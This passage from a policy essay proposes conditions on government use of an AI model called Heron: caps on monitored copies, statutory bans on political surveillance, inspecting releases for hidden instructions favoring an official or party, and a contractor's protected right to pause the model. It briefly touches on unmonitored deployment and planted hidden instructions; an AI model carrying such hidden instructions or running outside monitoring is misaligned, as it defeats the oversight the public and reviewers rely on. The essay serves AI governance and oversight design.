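A safety basis puts nearly all its duties on the contractor. An AI approval should also limit what agencies may do with the model. If reviewers approved Heron for 2,000 monitored copies, an agency should not be able to run 20,000 unmonitored copies on a classified network. The limits should apply to the model no matter who operates it, because the government could otherwise replace a contractor that objected. A contractor's refusal has the least effect in a program where the government owns everything, including the weights, and most of the staff stay when the operator changes.

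Some conditions concern misuse more than accidents. Congress could forbid particular uses by statute, such as building files on Americans because of their political views, so that the limits don't depend on a company's terms or a secretary's memo. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over uses that the law had left open, and an "all lawful uses" clause would be much safer if the law were clearer. Inspectors could also check the model at each release, including releases to agencies, for hidden instructions that favor an official or a party.

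The contractor needs a protected right to stop. If it paused a model or declined a use outside the approved limits, it would give the outside body its reasons in writing. The government could hire someone else, but it could not fine the contractor, exclude it from unrelated work or delay its other applications. The outside body would have to rule within days, because a contractor could abuse this right to gain leverage in a price dispute.

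These conditions would slow some military uses, and a rival government might not accept similar limits. A commander who needed more copies during an attack would have to use the emergency procedure and explain the decision afterward. Enforcing the conditions would be harder, because a department that breaks its own conditions is unlikely to punish itself. The contractor and the outside body would both need the right to sue the government, and judges would have to be willing to examine whether a national security claim is justified. The two rulings in the Anthropic case show that judges still disagree about how closely to examine such claims.
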